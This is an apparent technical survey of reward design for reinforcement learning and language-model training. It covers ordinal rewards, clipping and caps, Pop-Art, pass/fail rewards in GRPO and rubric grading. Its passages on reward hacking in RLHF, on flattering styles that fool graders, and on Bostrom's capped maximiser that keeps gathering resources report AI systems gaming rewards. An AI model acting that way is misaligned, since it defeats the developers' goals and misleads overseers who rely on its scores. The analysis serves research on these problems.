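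Fitting the Bradley–Terry model produces a set of rewards even when no rewards match the comparisons exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit minimises the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted preference rates, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 90%. The two rates of 60% imply a rate of only 69% for A over C, so no Bradley–Terry rewards match all three. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit puts a gap of 0.76 between the rewards for A and B and the same gap between B and C. If A and B are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the gaps become 0.45 and 0.89, so the spacing of the rewards depends on which pairs are compared most.

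### When error rates don't measure importance

A reward model that fits the rankings perfectly may still not measure how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements that nearly everyone would choose: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice. The preference rate measures how easily people can see which answer is better, so it is near 100% for both. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives them about the same reward gap, even though the medical correction matters much more.

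Rankings don't record how much better one answer is than another, which matters whenever training improves some answers at the expense of others. If one model fixes a medical error and another makes small improvements to two other answers, the second model wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only "better" or "worse" verdicts can always select the model the developer would prefer. Their theorem assumes noiseless verdicts, so it doesn't rule out inferring the strength of a preference from error rates. But they point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate an error rate for that pair.

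They instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five people gave more than 25,000 of these judgements and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The amounts clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the comparisons alone. The payments were hypothetical, however, and the test favours the model trained on them because it treats willingness to pay as the truth.

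Pooling different people's comparisons causes a further problem, even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose 60% of choices favour answer A over answer B. Everyone might value A more by 0.41, or three-quarters of people might value A more by 1.39 and choose it 80% of the time, while the rest value B more by 10 and almost never choose A. The average gap is 0.41 in favour of A in the first population and 1.46 in favour of B in the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that preference rates can't reliably identify the answer with the highest total value unless the probability of choosing an answer changes linearly with the gap in value. In that case, the average preference rate depends only on the average gap.

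### Learning from order alone

Another approach is to learn without recovering the spacing. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) builds on a decision process that Weng defined in 2011, in which each step earns a grade instead of a number. The learner estimates how often each action leads to each grade, then picks the action most likely to earn a better grade than a random alternative, counting ties as half.

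With enough training, the ordinal learner did about as well as an ordinary learner using the original rewards on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum. When the lowest reward was subtracted from each reward and the result divided by 100, a neural-network version of the ordinary learner solved the pendulum task in only 60% of episodes, while the ordinal version solved it in nearly all of them. This change only shifts and scales the rewards, so the test shows that the ordinary learner is sensitive to their zero point and step size. It doesn't test sensitivity to the relative spacing between grades.

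Part of the motivation came from medicine, where no number of cured patients should make up for a death. Ordinary rewards allow this trade unless the penalty for a death is infinite. Ranking actions by how often they give the better result doesn't solve the problem, because it would favour a treatment that cures 90% of patients and kills 10% over one that leaves every patient stable.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) applies the same idea to policy gradients. Eight attempts start from the same state, and at chosen moments a judge compares each pair of attempts still running, based on what happens from then on. Each attempt scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and its average score becomes the advantage of the action it took at that moment. An attempt that beats five of the other seven and loses to two gets (5 − 2)/7 ≈ 0.43. Applying any increasing function to the returns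 from that moment on leaves these advantages unchanged, but applying one to each step's reward may change them.

Yu proves that the average update replaces the return with a win rate against the other attempts still running. This keeps the best policy stable in a deterministic environment, but it can favour the wrong action when outcomes are uncertain. Yu gives the example of choosing between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The gamble averages −1.1 but wins 90% of comparisons, so training moves towards it.

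Yu compared this method with GRPO using the actual returns in simulated control tasks. The two were equivalent on LunarLander, a landing task, with scores of 262 and 252. On three other tasks, results varied too much between runs to tell whether they were equivalent. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Yu also tested PPO, a policy-gradient method that learns a baseline from numerical rewards. PPO scored 4,488, while training on comparisons alone scored 1,481, or 2,196 with a baseline learned from the comparisons.

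Yu also tried fitting a reward to the same comparisons and training on it with PPO. On LunarLander, the fitted reward agreed with only 70% of the comparisons, and the resulting policy scored 205, compared with 262 from using the comparisons directly. On HalfCheetah, the fitted reward agreed with 99%, and the policy scored 2,371, about as good as the direct method with a baseline. Yu therefore recommends checking how many comparisons a fitted reward reproduces before training on it. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) also avoids fitting a reward. It estimates only which of two policies is better, by majority vote, so it works even when the noise curve is unknown.

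### Grades without a code

A judge who only compares two options can't report that both are bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, collect grades, which keep this information, but use only their order. Their method, R4, takes one attempt from each grade, predicts each attempt's return with a reward model, and ranks the predictions. The training loss is the average squared difference between rank and grade. If three attempts have grades 1, 2 and 0 and predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. An earlier method needed preset boundaries between grades and pushed all returns with the same grade towards the middle of that grade's range.

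Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the grades contain no errors and the reward model is flexible enough, the best-fitting rewards are exactly those that put every higher-graded attempt above every lower-graded one. These rewards can have very different spacings but all have the same loss, so which one is learned depends on the network and how it was trained. The policy then maximises the expected return under that reward.

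In practice, this worked well on simulated robots. With simulated grades, R4 learned significantly faster than four other methods in three of six tasks and reached higher final returns in four of the six. Eight people then graded 100 attempts per task on one or both of two tasks, using 4 to 12 grades. They rated the workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. R4 beat the earlier grading method on both tasks.

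### Judges that compare and judges that score

Language models now do much of this judging. Yu asked Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge 2,046 written descriptions of LunarLander attempts. The models scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked groups of descriptions, and compared pairs directly. For each pair, Yu then checked whether the models favoured the description of the attempt with the higher simulator return, counting a tie as half correct.

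| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Tied pairs when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger model, ranked slightly better than Flash-Lite but scored slightly worse, because it created many ties by giving 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. When scores differed, Flash's were right about 61% of the time and Flash-Lite's about 63%. Ties explain most of the gap between scoring and ranking for Flash-Lite and about half of it for Flash. The true gap may be larger, since tied pairs were probably harder to judge.

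The simulator's returns were an imperfect standard too. In many attempts that ran out of time, the craft was standing still on the pad and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly. A judge told to reward coming to rest on the pad could reasonably count these as successes.

Yu then trained policies on Flash-Lite's rankings, with an added instruction to finish on the left half of the pad. In all five runs the craft learned to finish on the left, but only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the comparisons contained no errors. Almost every attempt crashes early in training, and the judge's accuracy at telling similar crashes apart was close to chance.

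Errors on close pairs do little harm when there are also clear pairs to learn from. In a separate LunarLander test, reversing a quarter of all comparisons at random cut the score from 262 to 70, while a similar number of errors concentrated on close pairs left it at 258. Using comparisons doesn't remove systematic errors. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a GPT-4 judge favoured models from its own provider by 0.41 in log-odds, which multiplies their odds of winning by about 1.5.

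### Averaging grades anyway

Many people who collect grades average them. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article mentioning Likert scales and analysing ordinal data treated the grades as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can produce false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two averages, and that averaging several grades for each item did not help.

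Average grades can reverse the order of two systems' average quality when the best answers all get the same top grade, however good they are. Suppose quality is continuous and judges round it to a grade from 1 to 5, with everything above 4.5 graded 5 and everything below 1.5 graded 1. System A's quality is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 4, and System B's is normally distributed with mean 4.2 and standard deviation 0.5. A has the higher average quality, but its average grade is 3.7 and B's is 4.2.

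Liddell and Kruschke recommend the *ordered-probit model*, which estimates the underlying quality and the cut-offs between grades. But it gets its spacing by assuming a normal distribution, much as the Bradley–Terry model does by assuming logistic noise.

Defenders of averaging reply that it usually does little harm. *Development of the SWB-HL*, a study of well-being in older adults with hearing loss, cites work finding that averaging five-point grades is appropriate unless responses are extremely skewed. In its own data, the average grades for 18 questions correlated at 0.92 with the averages from an ordered-probit model. *Under my umbrella* describes a dataset in which both approaches found similar variation in effects between studies. But *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* found signs that averaging had distorted the results of a real rating study.

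These comparisons are weak evidence about the policies that training is likely to find. A high correlation across survey questions shows that averaging works for typical cases, but an optimizer moves towards whatever has the highest average grade, even if it is a case where averaging fails.

Sometimes every increasing code puts two groups' averages in the same order. This happens when one group *stochastically dominates* the other, meaning that it has at least as large a share at or above every grade. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking for this. In one of its invented examples, 40% of marines say they are never sad and 30% say they are always sad, compared with 5% and 20% of students, so neither group dominates. With the five answers coded 1 to 5, students have the higher average sadness, at 3.62 against 2.75. If "always"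 is coded as 20 instead of 5, marines have the higher average, at 7.25 against 6.62.

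## What does clipping, capping or rounding a reward do?

A cap reduces every reward above it to the same value, while the square root and the logarithm change the gaps between rewards but keep different rewards different. If a designer caps rewards at 5, guaranteed payoffs of 6 and 10 both become 5, so an optimizer that can get either one has no reason to prefer 10.

A cap can also reverse a choice, as the square root did when the delivery robot chose between a certain 4 and an equal chance of 0 or 10. Capping rewards at 5 leaves the 4 unchanged but lowers the gamble's mean from 5 to 2.5, so the certain 4 is now better. Some reversal was unavoidable, because when an optimizer can randomise, a new reward always reverses the order of at least two policies unless it keeps the whole ranking or makes all policies equal.

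As with other curves, it matters whether the designer caps each step's reward or the whole return.

| Choice | No cap | Cap of 5 on each step | Cap of 5 on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 6, or certain 10 | 10 | Tie | Tie |
| Certain 4, or an equal chance of 0 or 10 | Gamble | Certain 4 | Certain 4 |
| 4 then 4, or 9 then 0 | 9 then 0 | 4 then 4 | Tie |

A floor has the opposite effect on risk. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −2 for every trip on a safe road. On a dangerous road, one trip in ten ends in a crash and a reward of −100, and the other trips get 0. The safe road has the higher average reward, −2 against −10. If the designer raises every reward below −1 to −1, the averages become −1 and −0.1, and the dangerous road has the higher one. Clipping rewards on both sides therefore discourages taking a small chance of a large gain and encourages taking a small risk of a large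 loss.

### A capped maximiser keeps going

Capping a reward removes the incentive to exceed the target, but a system may keep working to become more certain that it has reached it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI system gets a reward of 1 if it makes at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then the probability that it has made a million. After making them it might be 99.9% sure, since it could have miscounted. Counting again might raise this to 99.99%, and making spares or building better sensors might raise it further. Because each step slightly increases the expected reward, a system that maximises expected reward has no reason to stop.

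Capping a reward makes a small chance of a very large reward less attractive. A 1% chance of a reward of 1,000 has a mean of 10, which is more than a certain reward of 5. With a cap of 5, that mean falls to 0.05, while the certain reward is still 5.

One reply to Bostrom is to subtract a penalty for effort from the reward. If each recount adds 0.0009 to the reward but incurs a penalty of 0.001, the system stops recounting. But the penalty has to cover everything people would mind the system using or damaging, because using or damaging anything it omits doesn't lower the reward.

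Another reply is to replace maximising with *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough, such as any plan with a 95% chance of success. Bostrom objected that this rule doesn't determine which good-enough plan the system picks. A plan that uses enormous resources to make success nearly certain also qualifies, and it might be the first one the system finds. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that nothing in the rule stops a satisficer from turning itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser would also meet the threshold.

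Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) avoids this problem by choosing at random among the good options, for example the best 10% of the actions that a trusted policy would take. No action can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If that policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, with n in place of ten. A KL penalty also gives one, but only if the reward is bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.5, the best policy changes the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4.

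Bostrom's argument concerns a system that already plans to maximise its expected reward. If a system almost always reaches the cap, training on a capped reward pushes it only weakly to reach the cap more often. In the two-route example at the start, the average policy-gradient update was p(1 − p) times the difference in return. If one route reaches a cap of 1 and the other earns 0, the update is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A system could still learn to plan in the way Bostrom describes, but a capped training reward doesn't by itself produce such a system.

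### How clipping changed Atari games

The best-known use of reward clipping is in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), in which a DeepMind team trained a neural network, the deep Q-network or *DQN*, to play seven Atari video games from the screen image. The network estimates the return of each action. After each move, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

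Large rewards produce large targets and therefore large adjustments. Scores vary enormously between Atari games, so "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, in order to use the same step size in every game. The paper warned that this could hurt performance, because the system could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. A 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect for whole-number scores.

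*Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600. Clipping makes each count as 1, so eating 20 pellets, worth 200 points in total, earns twenty times as much reward as eating a 1,600-point ghost. The system trained on clipped rewards ate pellets and never chased ghosts.

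van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that clipping makes a system maximise how often it scores instead of how much. That happens to be a good strategy in many Atari games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping produced a significantly higher mean score than the other methods in one comparison, and attributed its generally good results to the way the games are designed. But a designer has to know this about the games in advance. In a task where one rare event matters more than many common ones, the same clipping would be a mistake.

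### Rescaling the targets instead

van Hasselt and colleagues looked for a way to keep the adjustments at a manageable size without changing the reward. Their method, *Pop-Art*, standardises the targets that the network learns from. The network's last layer multiplies a set of features h by weights w and adds a constant b. Pop-Art then converts the result back into game points:

predicted return = spread × (w × h + b) + mean.

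For each new target, training takes three steps.

1. Update the running mean and spread of the targets.
2. Change w and b so that every predicted return stays exactly as it was. The new w is the old w times (old spread / new spread), and the new b is (old spread × old b + old mean − new mean) / new spread.
3. Standardise the target with the new mean and spread, and train the network on the difference between this and its standardised output.

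Suppose the mean is 10 and the spread 5, and that in some state h = 1, w = 2 and b = 0. The predicted return is 5 × 2 + 10 = 20. A target of 410 then arrives from a different state. If each new target gets a weight of 0.1 in the running averages, the mean rises to 50 and the spread to about 120. The second step changes w to 0.083 and b to −0.333, which keeps the prediction for the first state at 120 × (0.083 − 0.333) + 50 = 20. Without this step, the prediction would jump to 120 × 2 + 50 = 290, although nothing about that state has changed. The network then trains on a standardised target of (410 − 50)/120 = 3 instead of 410.

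Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, for any weight κ, a standardised target can be no further than √((1 − κ)/κ) from zero, however large the raw target is. This limit is 3 for κ = 0.1 and about 100 for κ = 0.0001.

They tested the second step separately by training a network to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, with 65,535 as every thousandth example. When they rescaled the targets without preserving the network's outputs, errors on the ordinary numbers rose after each 65,535. The full method avoided this and learned much better.

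Pop-Art applies a positive affine transformation to the targets and undoes it in the predictions, so it doesn't change the reward. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can favor long episodes over short ones. Pop-Art avoids this problem by subtracting the mean from the whole predicted return and adding it back at the end of the network.

van Hasselt and colleagues compared Pop-Art with clipping on 57 Atari games, using an improved version of DQN and 200 million frames of training per game. They measured the size of the network's adjustments in each game. With neither method, typical sizes varied between games by a factor of more than a million, which made it impossible to find one step size for all of them. Clipping reduced this to a factor of almost 10,000, and Pop-Art to less than 100.

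| Game | What changed when Pop-Art replaced clipping |
|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | The system actively hunted ghosts and scored higher |
| Centipede, Gopher | Dramatically higher scores |
| Frostbite | From below 50% of human performance to near human level |
| Time Pilot | The system rushed to shoot the mothership and scored lower |
| Video Pinball, Star Gunner | Substantially lower scores |

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was 0.4% in its favour, but the mean was 34% because its scores were far higher on a few games.

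A distorted reward can lead to a higher true score, as it did in the game Time Pilot. Shooting the mothership earns many points and moves the game to the next level, but the system trained on clipped rewards ignored it and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which meant that both the clipped and unclipped systems considered only the next dozen or so seconds. Over such a short horizon, the number of hits was a better guide to the final score than the real points were. Restoring the true reward helps only to the extent that the rest of the training setup can use it.

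Later results support Pop-Art's main claim but also show its limits. DeepMind used it to train a single network on all 57 games, and *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that with unclipped rewards and no Pop-Art, the network learned nothing on at least half of them. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), multiplying the rewards in a simple catching game by 1,000 cut an ordinary learner's score from 0.993 to 0.002, while a learner with Pop-Art scored 0.996. Dividing the rewards by 1,000 left both learners little better than chance. All three reward scales rank every policy identically, so the training procedure caused the failures, not the goal.

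For single Atari games, *target compression* has mostly replaced Pop-Art. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this method, which trains the network on a compressed version of the return and has been used in several large systems, including Agent57. Unlike clipping, it keeps large rewards distinct from small ones. But it averages the targets after compressing them, so in a game with a lot of randomness it can make the learner risk-averse, as the square root did.

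### A cap that rescued training

A cap is easier to justify when it applies to one problematic term rather than the whole reward. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained simulated robots to reach a target position and stay there. The reward had a position term and a penalty on squared speed. They included the penalty because engineers traditionally use one to discourage wild movement.

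When a reward penalizes the square of speed, rare fast movements can dominate it. For the Pendubot, a two-link arm that has to swing up and balance, the position term lies between −11 and 1. If a joint spins at 20 radians per second, a speed penalty with a weight of 1 subtracts 400. Zhang and colleagues capped the squared speed at 4, left the position term unchanged, and measured the longest time each robot stayed on target.

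| Robot | No speed penalty | Uncapped penalty | Capped penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | 6.87 s | 0.018 s | 5.72 s |
| Franka arm | 14.58 s | 0.008 s | 9.46 s |

These figures come from one run of each kind, but averages over five runs showed the same pattern. The cap mainly helped the *critic*, the network that predicts returns and supplies the baseline. Its average squared error on the Pendubot fell from about 26 million to about 1,000. The critic trains on squared errors, so without the cap, a few very fast movements had outweighed everything else it needed to learn.

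Above the cap, a fast movement and a much faster one receive the same penalty. This did little harm because the position term still rewarded good movements more than bad ones. A robot that overshoots spends less time near the target, so it earns less even without a speed penalty. Removing the penalty worked even better. The cap therefore made training work by weakening a term the task didn't need, so the increase from 0.018 to 5.72 seconds is weaker evidence for clipping than it might seem.

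### Ceilings against reward hacking

Another reason to cap a reward from a learned model is that its highest values may be the least reliable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2026, first posted in February 2025), Fu, Zhao and colleagues studied *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. They used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, to judge how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

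With the raw reward, the win rate rose and then collapsed once the average reward passed about 6, while the reward kept rising. Capping the reward at 5 made the collapse much less severe, as did raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

Fu and colleagues recommend a smooth ceiling instead of a hard one:

new reward = σ(old reward − reward of a reference answer),

averaged over several reference answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the chance that people prefer the new answer to the reference, so it is the same identity curve as in IPO. An answer that scores 2 above the reference gets 0.88, one that scores 5 above gets 0.993, and one that scores 10 above gets 0.99995. There are no exact ties, but there is almost nothing to gain beyond the first few points.

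The comparison with other methods used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts, with win rates adjusted for length. The starting model scores 50% by definition.

| Training reward | Win rate after one pass through the data | Win rate of the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
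| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Every method produced a checkpoint with a win rate of about 70% (last column), so bounding the reward didn't improve the best model, but it gave the team much longer to stop training before the model got worse. Fu and colleagues say that hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough.

Clipping rewards around their running mean failed completely. The limits move with the rewards, so the ceiling rises as the model finds higher-scoring answers, and an answer with an above-average reward always keeps some advantage. The log-sigmoid curve of Wang and colleagues has a fixed ceiling but no floor. Training with it produced the best single checkpoint, but performance then fell below that of the starting model.

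Rescaling the reward by its minimum and maximum did nearly as well as the sigmoid after one pass through the data, even though at any one moment it only shifts and scales the rewards and so creates no ties. Dividing all rewards by a large range has the same effect as raising the KL penalty, and raising the penalty also reduced hacking. Part of the benefit of bounding the reward may therefore come from making it smaller relative to the penalty. The sigmoid's shape seems to matter too, because it held up better in a second pass, when the rescaled reward failed.

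A more direct argument for a ceiling is that the reward model was less accurate at high scores. Its predicted chance of beating the reference matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, but above that the actual win rate dropped suddenly. A designer who can find such a point has a reason to put the ceiling there, though it will differ between reward models. The ceiling may also matter less with other training methods. Fu and colleagues saw no hacking when they used GRPO, which has no critic for large rewards to disrupt.

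### Pass or fail

Rounding to pass or fail gives every answer above a cutoff a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The expected reward is then the probability of passing. This may be what the designer wants for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but for essays or research reports, it gives the same reward to many answers of differing quality on each side of the cutoff.

GRPO has particular trouble with these regions because it compares answers only within a group. If all the answers to a prompt pass, or all fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance of this for a group of G answers that each pass with probability p:

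pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Chance that one answer passes | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% |

A model's starting ability can therefore determine whether training begins. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model solved only 0.08% of school mathematics problems with a plain prompt, so 99.4% of groups would have been entirely wrong. With the reward unchanged, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups provide a signal.

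An average success rate can be misleading because prompts differ in difficulty. If a model passes half of its prompts 1% of the time and the other half 99% of the time, its average is 50%, but 92% of its groups give no signal, compared with 0.8% if it passed every prompt 50% of the time. Training tends to move models towards this split, as they learn to pass easy prompts every time and keep failing impossible ones.

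*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured how often groups had no variation over five GRPO runs of 120 steps each. The share was 68% for prompts labelled unlearnable, 53% for learnable prompts and 21% for easy ones. The average, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind, is about 35%.

These groups make training logs hard to interpret. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run with a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics in which 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma nearly stopped the run because it looked broken, but the model was learning steadily from the other 30%. In an earlier run, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model, so there was never a success to reinforce. Verma recommends recording the share of groups that are all right and the share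 that are all wrong, because the average reward doesn't separate these cases.

A KL penalty can still change the model on a group with no reward signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* collected 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts, and trained on those alone. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates, so training mostly kept the model close to its starting policy.

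*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints performed worse when they had a larger share of problems where every sampled answer was wrong, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that these problems cause the poor performance, since a weaker model will get more problems entirely wrong anyway. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all get the same reward and draws others in their place. This restores the number of useful groups in each update, but the model still learns nothing from the discarded prompts.

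### Rewarding "I don't know"

A pass/fail reward also gives an honest refusal the same reward as a wrong answer, 0, so a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than refusing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks this tie by giving a reward c, between 0 and 1, for falling back on a safe option. An attempt that succeeds with probability s has an expected reward of s, so the model should attempt the task only if s is greater than c.

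Ordinary training often failed to reach this goal, though the goal is sensible. In one experiment, a small network could solve a maze for a reward of 1 or walk to a nearby safe square for a reward of 0.4. Hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. GRPO and a similar method both learned within a few steps to go to the safe square every time. In tests of the similar method, this happened whenever the safe square's reward was 0.3 or more, while at 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square.

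Early in training the network solved few mazes, so the safe square gave a higher reward on average. Once every attempt in a group ended there, all the rewards were equal and the network could not learn to leave. The third grade had removed one flat region but led training into another. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks towards zero as any single outcome becomes certain.

They replaced the expected reward with

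(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error).

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model towards success even when it almost always falls back. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, but the success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower than with pass/fail rewards.

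This curve makes the goal easier to learn by changing it. Suppose a model's success rate on a problem, s, is below c and can't improve. The expected reward is highest if the model never tries, but the new objective is highest if it tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − s) of the time. With c at 0.8 and a success rate of 10%, that is 22% of the time. If s is above c, both objectives are highest when the model always tries.

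### Partial credit

When a judge grades answers against a rubric, the designer can choose pass/fail or partial credit for each criterion. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) shows that pass/fail grades can hide large changes in the underlying scores. Suppose a judge has a private score for each answer and passes those above 5. Four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 9. Training then triples every score's distance from 5, so the scores become −4, 2, 8 and 17. The failing answers are now much worse and the passing ones much better, but the verdicts are still two fails and two passes. Adding more pass/fail criteria doesn't help, because the same thing can happen on each one.

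Adding a third grade reveals the change. If the judge marks scores between 3 and 5 as "partly met", the second answer drops from partly met to not met. Cole proves that if scores follow a joint normal distribution, two fixed cutoffs per criterion are enough to detect any such stretch. Cole tested this on a language-model judge's grades on seven criteria for two sets of mathematics and science problems, constructing one stretch for each criterion in each set. None of the 14 stretches could be detected from pass/fail grades. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected a 1.5-fold stretch at least 96.5% of the time, though it was given both score distributions in advance.

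Finer grades can't reveal every change. If training moves all the criteria in the same pattern as real improvement would, the grades look the same as if the model had improved, however many grades there are. A confident or flattering style could do this. Cole constructed two policies whose tables of grades were identical but whose implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. This proves that grading has this limit, but four searches found no exact case produced by ordinary training. Cole recommends rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, together with an outside check on accuracy.

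The Chinese company StepFun replaced a three-level reward with a two-level one when training a model to write research reports. According to its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), a judge marked each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, and each grade initially had its own reward. Judges agreed with one another, and with human experts, less often on "partially satisfied" than on the other two grades, and StepFun worried that this would make the reward unstable. It therefore gave a desirable criterion 1 if the report fully satisfied it and 0 otherwise, and applied the full penalty for an undesirable criterion even if the report only partially matched it.

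Rounding "partially satisfied" down to "not satisfied" on a desirable criterion can reduce or increase the noise, depending on which grades the judges confuse. If a judge wavers between "partially" and "not satisfied", rounding reduces the variation in reward from 0.5 to 0. If the judge wavers between "partially" and "fully", rounding increases it from 0.5 to 1. Low agreement on the middle grade could come from either kind of confusion. A team could find out which by having several judges grade the same reports and counting each kind of disagreement.

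Cole's evidence is about detecting changes in a model and StepFun's reason is about giving it a steady training signal, so a team can act on both. It can train on the strict rewards and also record all three grades, which the judge already produces. The team would then see a growing share of "not satisfied" among the failures even if the reward stayed the same.

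## Does standardising rewards within a group change the goal?

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which only shifts and scales the rewards within that group. But each question has its own divisor. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model gets one question right half the time and another 1% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so GRPO multiplies the first question's rewards by 2 and the second's by 10. The divisor also changes during training. Once the model gets the second question right half the time, that question's multiplier falls to 2.

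### The curves that training climbs

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what this does when rewards are simply right or wrong. Let p be the chance that the model answers a question correctly. The gradient of p is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise p fastest. The common training methods differ in how they weight the sampled answers. For one question, the average update comes to

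(a number that depends on p) × (gradient of p).

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of a function h(p) whose derivative is that number. Each method therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of some h(p) over all questions, whether or not its designers intended this.

*REINFORCE*, the plain policy gradient, gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0. Its expected update for each prompt is the gradient of p, the probability that a sampled answer is right, so it increases the average success rate. *Rejection sampling* discards the wrong answers and averages over the right ones, which divides the gradient by p. Since 1/p is the derivative of log p, this method increases the average of log p instead. With very large groups, GRPO divides the gradient by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)). Since 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, where arcsin x is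 the angle whose sine is x, GRPO increases the average of 2 arcsin √p. Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), would increase the average log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

| Method | Curve h(p) | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Dividing by the variance | log[p/(1 − p)] | 4 | 11 | 101 |

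All four curves rise with p, but training applies the curve to each question's success rate before averaging over questions, which can change which of two improvements scores higher. Suppose a model has limited capacity and can either go from 50% to 55% on one question or from 1% to 3% on another. The first option adds more to average success, but the second adds more to the arcsine objective, about 0.15 against 0.10. A rise from 97% to 99% also adds about 0.15, because the curve is as steep near certain success as near certain failure. Dividing by the standard deviation is therefore a poor way to favour hard questions specifically.

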